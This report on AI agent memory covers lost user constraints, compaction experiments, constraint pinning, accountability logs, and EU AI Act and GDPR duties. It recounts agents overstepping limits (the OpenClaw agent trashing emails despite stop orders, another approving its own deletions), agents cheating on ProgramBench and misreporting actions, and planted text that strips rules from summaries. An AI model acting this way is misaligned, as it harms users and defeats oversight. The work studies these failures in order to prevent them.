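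Jia also asked side questions about which rules and facts the agent took to be in force. One small model picked the right courier but got all three side questions wrong, so a correct result doesn't prove that the agent kept track of its commitments. Jia reports that 31 of 32 combinations of model and setup changed rank when scored on these side questions instead of task success. This is less striking than it sounds, because even two closely related measures would move most of the 32 combinations by one or two places.

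In NCP-Bench, a narrator may change an established fact only by accounting for the change. If the narrator has said that a door is locked, for example, a character can't walk through it until someone unlocks it. The ledger then marks the old fact as no longer true but keeps it on file. By the same rule, an assistant may change its position if it accounts for the change.

Suppose that on day 5 the assistant tells Alice her figures will include a breakdown by region, and on day 40 it learns that the auditor is checking only the totals. It could write to her: "I said you would get a regional breakdown, but the audit covers only the totals. Will those do?" Or it could send the totals on day 47 without mentioning the breakdown. Both depart from what it said on day 5, and a checker that only looks for contradictions might flag both. But asking Alice gives her the chance to object or to release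 the assistant from that part of the promise. If the assistant just sends the totals, she has to find the discrepancy herself, and she may no longer have the old message.

How open the assistant must be about changing its position depends on who relies on the earlier one. If it told Ben that the office closes at six and then learns that it closes at five, it should correct itself, but it doesn't need his consent. If it promised Ben something, it must tell him about the change and also needs him to release it from the promise.

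To admit a change, an agent must know its previous position. GPT-6 Luna can usually identify it if it has the record. Zhu and colleagues tested this with details about the user, such as a current coworking space, rather than the agent's own statements. When the model had the whole history of a detail that had gone through ten versions, it named the previous version in 89% of cases, while a search over the raw history gave 82%. With thirty versions, the figures fell to 64% and 8%. Few promises change thirty times, so an ordinary dated record of what the assistant said, and to whom, should be enough.

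The 30-day timer deletes the note about the regional breakdown on day 35. When the assistant learns about the audit's scope on day 40, it can't tell Alice that it has changed its position, because it no longer has a record of the earlier one.

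## User constraints and how they get lost

Alice is waiting for her figures, so she will notice sooner or later if they don't come. But the user who told the assistant to ask before paying more than 500 euros isn't waiting for anything, so if the assistant loses that limit, the user may not find out until it makes a larger payment without asking.

### What counts as a user constraint

A user constraint is a lasting instruction on how an agent may do a task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a side constraint and identify it by asking whether removing the instruction would leave the task the same but make more ways of doing it acceptable. In their example, a user asks an agent to email Sarah that the user will be late and, from now on, to show drafts before sending anything. Telling Sarah is the task goal, while showing drafts is a constraint that also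 covers later emails until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends.

| | Office example | What completes or ends it | Likely first sign that the agent has lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task goal | "Pay this month's invoices" | Payment of the last invoice | An unpaid invoice |
| Preference | "Use metric units" | A change of mind | A figure in feet |
| Constraint | "No payment above 500 euros without asking me" | The user lifts it, or its scope ends | A large payment |
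| Promise | "I'll send Alice the audited figures" | Delivery, or release by Alice | A message from Alice |

Wang and colleagues count preferences as one of five types of side constraint. The other four limit what an agent may do, what information it may pass on, how it must reach an answer and what form its replies take. Grouping them makes sense for testing memory, since a summary can drop any of them. But an agent needs the user's permission to depart from a constraint, while it may depart from a preference for a good reason, such as giving measurements in feet to an American supplier.

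Constraints and promises are both commitments, but an agent can't finish keeping a constraint. The assistant fulfils its promise to Alice by sending one email, but it can respect the spending limit for fifty invoices and still break it on the fifty-first. A constraint also has no due date for software to track. The agent needs the spending limit before every payment.

### Constraints the agent has inferred

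People seldom write out all their rules; more often they correct the agent when it gets something wrong. *MindMemOS* (2026), a design for agent memory, separates corrections that a user addresses to the memory system from those the system infers from complaints about the agent's work. Suppose the user removes a client from the copy line of an email and writes "not her, please". The correction could apply to that email, to that client or to all clients. MindMemOS keeps corrections that matter only for the current task out of lasting memory, and stores others with the conditions under which they apply.

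*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system for coding agents, which turns a correction into a lasting rule only if it can base the rule on the user's own words. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive.

This caution seems right, because an agent that infers a constraint wrongly will obey a limit that nobody set. Even a correctly inferred constraint is easy to lose for good, since the user never wrote it down and may not know the agent was following it. The assistant could avoid both problems by asking once: "Should I leave clients off internal emails from now on?" If the user says yes, the assistant can treat the constraint as stated.

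### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was going through her email. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the session into a summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in her account of the incident, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

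A screenshot shows the agent running a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message in which the agent admits to trashing and archiving hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

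Yue's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the summary itself. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the rule had survived, because her question had just repeated the rule and a model will readily agree with such a question. Her explanation also doesn't account for the stop messages, which she says came after the compaction. Perhaps they didn't reach the model while it was working. Yue also considered another cause. She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

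After the incident, the agent wrote the approval rule into its memory. The rule would have been safer if it had been there from the start, at least if it was in the core file that OpenClaw loads every session.

### The same inbox, a hundred times

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from Enron. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. After that, a scripted user said things like "Keep going" and never approved a deletion. The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each five times, using a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

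Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any session. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the rule was missing from the summary. When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of them, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

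The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 8% is very rough because the 25 sessions share only five summaries. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so an agent told to continue from it would have good reason to delete emails.

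In a larger test, researchers inserted 15 constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and online research, compacted the histories by several methods and checked whether each constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints remained. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini preserved the most, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

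Users can make their constraints somewhat more likely to survive compaction. In one setup, a summary kept 36% of the constraints that came at the start of the history and 80% of those that came just before compaction. Calling a constraint important raised its retention rate in the same setup from 24% to 38%. Retention also depended heavily on the length of the history, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens.

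The 17% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because the researchers added the constraints to unrelated conversations. When they tested 126 constraints that were already part of real software tasks, the best method still kept only 28.6%. But when a model then had to choose between obeying and violating each constraint, it obeyed in 80% to 86% of cases after compaction. Presumably many of these constraints required what a competent programmer would do anyway. Losing a constraint matters most when it requires something the agent wouldn't do by default.

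### Company rules and safety norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared rules that models have no reason to follow unless told with rules that their training already supports. Each of its nine scenarios starts with a rule, continues with harmless work until the software compacts the history, and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program then checks the agent's tool call for violations, such as an email address outside the company. Chen ran seven models through 1,323 episodes.

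With the rule in the context window, no model ever broke it. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. GLM-5.1 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did in 59%. Whether the rule survived the summary made all the difference. Agents broke it in none of the 90 episodes in which it survived and in 38% of the 315 in which it didn't. (These counts include runs in which planted text tried to get the rule dropped, an attack that worked on several models.)

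| Rule | Type | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company | 67 |
| No email to outside addresses | Company | 62 |
| No status reports by email | Company | 43 |
| No purchase above $100 | Company | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | Company | 33 |
| Don't destroy production data | Safety | 14 |
| Don't read secret keys | Safety | 10 |
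| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Safety | 0 |
| Don't switch off audit logging | Safety | 0 |

Violations of company rules rose by 50 points on average, and violations of safety norms by 6. A model learns in training not to give out social security numbers, and compaction doesn't change its weights. But it could not have learned this particular company's $100 limit that way. The office user's 500-euro limit is the same kind of rule, so it is among those most at risk.

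Agents that were never given a rule made the forbidden tool call 47% of the time, so losing a rule seems mostly to return an agent to its ordinary behaviour. Chen notes that DeepSeek made the call more often after compaction (59%) than without any rule (37%), and suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. This difference needs a larger test, because each figure comes from 27 episodes and the gap is only six episodes.

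The final request also makes some of these cases ambiguous. If a user sets a limit of $100 and later asks for something that costs $150, an agent might reasonably take the request as permission. Chen's test is therefore better suited to company rules, which the person asking may have no power to waive, than to limits users set for themselves. The inbox experiment doesn't have this problem because nobody asked for a deletion.

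Chen also swapped the models that wrote the summaries. GLM-5.1 violated the company rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who saves money by having another model write the summaries may thus cause an agent that rarely breaks rules to break them much more often.

### Why summaries drop rules

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that summaries probably lose rules first because they are meant to let the work continue, and an agent can continue without its rules, though it needs them to continue correctly. They ran coding agents on ProgramBench, where an agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The opening message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy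 the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program.

On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. The model writes each new summary from the previous one, so a rule that has dropped out can't easily come back. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. This difference may explain part of the rise, since the two GPT models also compacted more often and so probably weigh more heavily in the later averages. But Chen also found a build-up, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds of compaction.

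Asking a model to preserve user constraints is not enough. Salle and colleagues' prompt told the model to include constraints that should persist. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at constraints, but it still preserved fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

The agents' benchmark scores showed little sign of any loss. Compacting after 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their code because it was in files, whereas the rule against using the internet was only in the conversation. An agent that forgets a function's name will notice when it needs the name and can open the file, but it has no reason to look for a rule it has forgotten.

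Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given a total of 269 constraints before a compaction. They use "constraint" broadly, so that it includes details of what to build. The next summary preserved 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

- Requirements for a feature, such as what a page should show: 6.2% lost.
- Instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases: 35.9% lost.
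- Limits on what to touch: 36.8% lost.

Instructions on how to work and limits on what to touch disappeared about six times as often as feature requirements. These instructions and limits are what this report means by user constraints.

The 81% is far higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, but the tests are very different. Salle and colleagues' constraints were part of the work at hand, many described the product itself, and the judging model counted a constraint as kept even if the summary only implied it. With a judge from another model family, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. For a limit that a user states during real work, a loss of about a third is probably the better guide. Salle and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents went on to break the lost constraints.

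### Keeping rules out of the summary

Since summaries don't reliably preserve rules, software can store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, check each incoming user message for instructions that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated matter several turns later. The model recorded each one as a single sentence in a list, and the software attached the list to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting. In the two-option test, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

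The small model did worst on constraints about actions, such as not sending emails, and missed about 12% of them. Losing these constraints does the most harm. An operator could reduce the risk by showing users the list so they can check whether their constraints are on it.

Chen's version is called constraint pinning. Pinning exempts an item from compaction or expiry, so its exact wording stays in the context window. After each compaction, the software puts the pinned rules back and checks that they are all there. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history long enough to need compacting, and pinning still worked when Chen added 15 irrelevant pinned rules. It also didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, such as a purchase under the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was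 in the conversation but not pinned.

Pinning works only for constraints that exist as text, such as "No purchase above $100." If an agent has inferred a constraint from several corrections, somebody has to write it down before it can be pinned, which is another reason to confirm it with the user.

### From compaction to expiry

None of these studies used a timer. To see which results carry over, it helps to separate the chance that an agent loses a rule from the chance that it then breaks it. Let $k$ be the share of sessions in which the agent still has the rule, and let $v_{\text{kept}}$ and $v_{\text{lost}}$ be the violation rates with and without it. The overall rate is

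$$v = k\,v_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,v_{\text{lost}}$$

In the inbox experiment $k$ was 0.25, $v_{\text{kept}}$ was 0.08 and $v_{\text{lost}}$ was 0.37, which gives the observed 30%.

The experiments on summaries are almost no help in estimating $k$ under a timer. When the office assistant's 30-day timer deletes the spending limit, $k$ falls from one to zero unless a copy exists elsewhere. The rate $v_{\text{lost}}$ carries over to timers better, because an agent without a rule is in much the same position whatever removed it. Chen tested this directly by editing GLM-5.1's summaries. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

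Even so, $v_{\text{lost}}$ could be lower after expiry, because a timer doesn't rewrite "suggest deletions" as "delete", and because the user gives fresh instructions in a new session and may repeat the limit. It could instead be higher, because a user who set a limit five weeks ago has probably stopped checking whether the agent follows it.

A timer that counts from the day an instruction was written shouldn't reproduce the sixfold gap between kinds of instruction, because it applies the same limit to "show the total at the top" and "don't touch the database". A timer that counts from last use could bring the gap back, since a ban can easily go unused for a month.

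Dropping the oldest messages is the compaction method most similar to expiry, and it did worst in Chen's comparison. It led to violations in 38% of episodes, compared with 26% for an ordinary summary. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations. People tend to set their rules at the start, so deleting by age removes the rules before most of the work they govern.

*Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) explains that a memory search runs when the question is known, but a deletion policy has to be applied before the action that needs the memory exists. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that fixed deletion policies may discard information that is important but rarely needed. It cites results in which deleting memories according to a forgetting curve kept the store small and fast but substantially lowered task performance. Those results don't measure whether the agents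 respected user constraints.

Expiry is in one way an easier problem than summarization, because the date on which a timer will delete a user's limit is known in advance, while nobody can predict which sentence a summary will leave out. The software could ask the user the day before the deletion whether the limit still holds.

### Rules that agents break while they can still read them

Keeping a rule in the context window doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 12 models through 4,416 trials of a scripted debugging session. Near the start, the agent reads a policy file with eight rules. Three require something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five forbid something, such as using bullet points. The rules stay in the context window, but in the main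 condition the software adds about 10,000 tokens of cloud tool descriptions.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but in only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for the number would have missed the violations. Gamage found that violations increased with the amount of text rather than the number of turns, and that repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

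It isn't clear how far these results apply to a spending limit. All eight rules concern style, and Gamage acknowledges that the study didn't test how quickly agents stop obeying more serious rules. The trials also end with a request for a detailed incident report, which encourages bullet points. One model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length. And in the inbox experiment, the agent held off deleting emails for 100,000 tokens, almost three times the length of Gamage's longest trials. Agents probably obey a ban on a drastic action for longer than a ban on bullet points.

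Working habits fare worse. In the *TellOnce* study, Zhou and colleagues took rules from real corrections that users had given to coding agents, such as cleaning up temporary files. Six models followed 31.6% of the relevant rules without being told about them and 55.0% with all the rules in the context window. The figure rose to 70.1% when software also checked the agent's work against the rules as it went along. (The rules came from cases in which an agent had already ignored a correction, so they were harder than average.)

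Salle and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that forgetting doesn't explain every rule violation. Some of their agents began cheating on ProgramBench before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the context window, so losing the rules can't explain why the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already copying code has little incentive to include the rule against copying in its summary.

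An agent's memory shouldn't be the only safeguard for a rule if breaking it would do serious harm. If payment software blocks anything above 500 euros until the user approves it, the limit holds whether the agent has forgotten it or is ignoring it. Wang and colleagues deliberately left such a barrier out of their inbox, and Yue's agent evidently didn't have one either.

### Constraints that should lapse

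A constraint can also outlive its purpose. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories about a business and let the agents look up the original records behind two of them before making a decision. One memory said that a targeted discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. In half the episodes, a later record had withdrawn the ban, but the memory didn't show it.

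Agents looked up the record behind the ban in about a fifth of episodes. When the ban had been withdrawn, they still obeyed it in 77.3% of episodes. The wording of the memory seems to have discouraged them from checking, because when Nakayashiki replaced the ban with a neutral remark, they looked up the same record in 66.9% of episodes. Reserving one of the two lookups for the ban raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a related test, it worked about as well to add one sentence telling agents to prefer memories that limit an option they are considering.

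Much of the problem comes from limiting agents to two lookups. When they were allowed four, they checked the ban in 88.7% of episodes. An office assistant should look up every limit relevant to a payment, since it can usually make enough lookups to do so.

Dropping a limit too early is also worse than keeping it too long. If the assistant follows the 500-euro limit for an extra month, the user has to answer some unnecessary questions, but if it drops the limit a month early, the user may lose money. With permissions, keeping one too long is the worse mistake. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* includes a case in which an old company rule requires the agent to roll back the live system immediately after any failure, and the current rule forbids this. An agent that still follows the old rule could do damage. When in doubt, an agent should therefore lean towards keeping limits and dropping permissions.

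An agent that forgets a constraint is still bound by it, as it would be by a promise. Some constraints have a stated end. "Don't email the client until she is back at work" ends when she returns, and "no large payments in March" ends with March. The 500-euro limit has no stated end, so after 30 days there is still no reason to think the user has changed their mind.

An exception is easy to mistake for a withdrawal. If the assistant asks about a 900-euro invoice and the user says "yes, pay it", the limit has worked as intended and still applies to the next invoice. "You needn't ask about this supplier any more" changes the limit, but only for one supplier. TellOnce sensibly gives the user's current instructions precedence over stored rules, but removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it. Wang and colleagues' software adds constraints to the list attached to each summary and filters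 out duplicates, but it doesn't remove any constraints, so a user who no longer wants to see drafts could find the old instruction coming back after every compaction.

Inferred constraints should lapse more easily than stated ones, because the user never explicitly set them. Only the user's word should lift a stated limit. But if the assistant has left a client off internal emails since the user once corrected it for including her, and the user then copies her in twice, the assistant has good reason to doubt its rule. In that case, it is enough to ask the user whether the correction still applies.

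## Records for accountability and the right to erasure

Suppose the assistant pays a 900-euro invoice without asking. The user objects that the 500-euro limit was still in force, and the assistant replies that the user lifted it for this supplier three weeks ago. The assistant's memory can't settle the dispute, because the user is disputing that memory. The assistant may have summarized a one-time "yes, pay it" as a standing permission. Someone has to check the user's original message in a record that the assistant can't change.

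### A memory and a record

An accountability record is a log of what an agent did and why, for people who may have to review it. It may contain the same sentence as a memory, but it has different readers and different rules about changing it. The agent uses its memories to decide what to do next, so they should be short and current. If a supplier moves, the agent should replace the old address in its memory with the new one. It should keep the old address in the record, because if it sent a contract there, a reviewer needs to see that this was the address on file that day.

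The software that carries out the agent's tool calls, not the model, should log each call and its result, because Tang and colleagues found that small models sometimes report actions they never took. The model's stated reason for a payment is worth logging too, but only as a statement by the model.

A firm may also be tempted to change a record once a dispute begins. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that an outsider must be able to trust a log without trusting the firm that kept it. One safeguard is to give a copy to someone else. Another is to attach a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match, and an auditor can detect the change.

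The agent also mustn't be able to search the record in its ordinary work. If the office keeps its log in a folder that the assistant searches, deleting any mention of the client's illness from the memory store achieves little, because the next search may retrieve it from the log.

### What a reviewer needs

If a colleague asks why 480 euros left the account on day 10, a record with five parts would be enough to answer most follow-up questions.

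| Part of the record | For the 480-euro payment | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay this month's invoices", from the user | Whether anyone asked for the payment |
| Authority | The user's 500-euro limit, in force on day 10 | Whether the assistant could pay without asking |
| Action | A transfer for a numbered invoice, with the bank's confirmation | Whether the assistant paid or only reported paying |
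| Time | The date and hour of the transfer | Whether a new instruction came before or after it |
| What the agent had before it | The invoice, the memories the software had fetched and the latest summary | Whether the agent ignored a rule or never saw it |

Records can easily leave out who had authority. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* observes that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this isn't enough where people and agents share the work, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad handovers or supervision that nobody carried out.

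Records of human oversight can have the same gap. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns firms that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. They need to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, what should have made them step in and where they could take a problem. The record of a 900-euro payment should therefore include the name of the person who approved it, not just the word "approved".

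The information the agent had when it acted is the hardest part of the record to keep and often the most revealing. For instance, without the summary that Summer Yue's agent was working from, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent ignored her instruction to wait for approval or never saw it.

This part also gathers the most private information. On day 10, the context window may have included a note about the client's illness only because a search returned it along with the invoice. If the office saved the whole context window with every action, it would copy that note into the log each time. It could instead log an identifier for each memory and store the text once, with restricted access. A reviewer could still reconstruct what was in the model's context, and the office would have one copy to delete rather than forty.

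### Can the agent forget if the record survives?

A log like this seems to make it safe for the agent to forget freely. The log would preserve the evidence, and once the agent forgot the client's illness, it could no longer mention it in an email.

Keeping a commitment only in the log doesn't work while the commitment is still open. A log entry can prove that the assistant promised to send Alice the audited figures on day 47, but nobody reads the log that day, so the entry only helps her show afterwards that the assistant broke its promise. The spending limit has the same problem, because the assistant needs it before each payment and a reviewer opens the log after one.

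Finished tasks are better candidates for forgetting. Once the assistant has paid an invoice, it rarely needs to remember doing so. If the supplier sends the invoice again, payment software can check its number against those of invoices already paid.

An agent that has forgotten a payment can still answer questions about it if the operator puts the relevant log entries in its context window. The operator can remove them when the conversation ends. Without the entries, an assistant asked about the 480 euros might guess that the amount was below its limit. The guess would be right, but the colleague couldn't tell that it was a guess. A model can produce a plausible reason with or without a memory, so its explanation is only as good as the evidence in the context window. Neither the log entries nor a memory would show which part of the text led the model to pay.

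Correcting a mistake is harder, because nobody asks the assistant to check its records. Suppose a letter that arrives on day 50 mentions in passing that the supplier changed banks on day 8. An assistant that remembers paying the supplier on day 10 can work out that the money may have gone to a closed account, but one that has forgotten the payment will file the letter because it has no reason to open the log.

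The operator can leave a pointer in the agent's memory, such as "paid this supplier on day 10, see log entry 212". The pointer contains nothing sensitive, so it can last much longer than the details, and unlike a tombstone, it identifies where those details are recorded. The agent can also keep a lesson without the episode it came from, such as "check for new bank details before paying".

An agent can safely forget the details of a finished matter if a pointer remains for as long as a correction is possible, and if somebody can give the agent the log entries when it needs them. The law determines whether the firm may or must keep those entries.

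### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Others are part of products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An assistant that pays an office's invoices and answers its email probably isn't high-risk, but it would be if the office used it to rank job applicants.

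Three provisions matter here:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, who develops the system, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26(6) requires the deployer, who uses the system at work, to keep the logs under its control.

The provider and deployer must each keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* states this exception for deployers, and Article 19 repeats it for providers.

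Deleting the only copy of a log after 30 days would therefore break the rule. Six months may be too short as well. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, a firm that kept its logs for only six will have none left to show her, and it could struggle to argue that six months was appropriate for a hiring system.

The Act is much vaguer about what to log. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the log to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. This list leaves out who gave the instruction and on what authority, so a firm could probably satisfy it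 and still be unable to explain a disputed act.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some compliance guides, including IAPP's, still give the old date.

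Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring agent that a firm buys in November 2027 could be exempt from the logging duties for years. Replacing its underlying model might well count as a significant change, but the article is unclear on this.

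The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order the firms it supervises to keep the data and documents it needs to check their compliance. An operator that deletes logs on a schedule therefore needs a way to suspend deletion. The regulation also gives "Agentic AI" a code in its list of technologies for certification bodies, but Article 12 has no separate rules for agents.

### What the GDPR requires

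The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how long a firm may keep memories and logs. Its duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. In the example, the controller is the office, which also answers for the assistant's promises.

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, on storage limitation, allows a firm to keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, even if nobody asks for deletion. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, describes a Finnish case against a parking company. The regulator fined the company 75,000 euros, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to 70,000. An assistant that keeps every personal detail forever could expose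 its operator to a similar fine.

Article 17(1) adds a right to erasure on any of six grounds.

| Ground | How it might arise with an agent |
|---|---|
| (a) The firm no longer needs the data for its purpose | The client is back at work, so nobody has to plan around her illness |
| (b) The person withdraws consent and the firm has no other legal basis | The client had agreed to the note and changes her mind |
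| (c) The person successfully objects, or objects to direct marketing | A customer doesn't want offers based on old conversations |
| (d) The firm processed the data unlawfully | The assistant saved a diagnosis that the office had no right to store |
| (e) EU or national law requires deletion | A rule for the firm's sector sets a maximum period |
| (f) An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | A homework agent remembers a pupil's family |

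Article 17(3) lists five exceptions: freedom of expression, legal obligations and official tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only to the extent that keeping the data is necessary for that purpose. For agents' logs, the important ones are usually legal obligations, under point (b), and legal claims, under point (e). An obligation under point (b) must come from EU or member-state law, so a company policy of keeping all logs for ten years doesn't qualify, and neither does a promise to a colleague.

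Between use and deletion there is a third option, restriction. Under Article 18, a firm stores the data but may otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect somebody else's rights or for an important public interest. A person can demand this in four situations:

- They dispute the data's accuracy and the firm is checking it.
- The processing was unlawful but they prefer restriction to erasure.
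- The firm no longer needs the data but they need it for a legal claim.
- They have objected to the processing and the firm is weighing the objection.

The EDPB also recommends restricting data while a firm assesses a request to erase it and after the firm has lawfully refused such a request. For an agent, this means moving the entry out of reach of its search, so that the agent forgets it while the firm keeps the record for a few permitted purposes.

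Thirty-two authorities asked organisations in 2025 how they handle erasure, and 764 answered. The EDPB rates their compliance as average. Several of the faults it describes would be easy to repeat with an agent. More than a dozen authorities reported difficulties with the exceptions, which some organisations applied automatically rather than case by case. One organisation used its longest retention period for everything it held. Others confused closing an account with erasing the data behind it. One believed that personal data in emails didn't count, which would be a serious mistake for an assistant that works mostly through email.

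Half of the responding authorities had concerns about backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, but it then expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. An office that restores its assistant's memory after a crash would otherwise bring the client's illness back with it. (Whether deletion removes every trace is a separate technical question.)

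One regulator found that in most of the complaints it handled, the organisation could lawfully refuse to delete the data. But a refusal needs a legal reason. In Malta, the regulator ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep it. An operator that wants to keep its agent's logs because they might be useful should expect a similar decision.

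The seven main problems the EDPB identifies concern organisations' records in general, not AI agents specifically. Applying them to a memory store takes some judgement, especially since the EDPB is still working on guidelines about what counts as anonymous.

### The deleted ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit tested what happens when users want their conversations deleted and someone else wants them as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how it used their work. According to *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), the news organisations alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of these logs since 27 December 2023.

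In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still hadn't said whether it would set the chats aside without an order. On 13 May, Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

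OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. The OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) page lists whose deletions the order suspended:

| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores |

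OpenAI called the order an overreach and challenged it, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place on 26 June. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025) adds that OpenAI hadn't met the high bar for overturning such an order.

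The inference has some merit, because the surviving logs will understate the copying if users who copy articles delete their chats more often than others. But people also delete chats about their health, marriages and jobs, and the order covered those too in order to capture evidence of copying. A sample of the deleted chats might have been enough to show whether they differed from the rest. In its commentary *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the law firm Duane Morris sees an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate arrangements that respect privacy, and OpenAI might have done better to offer one in January.

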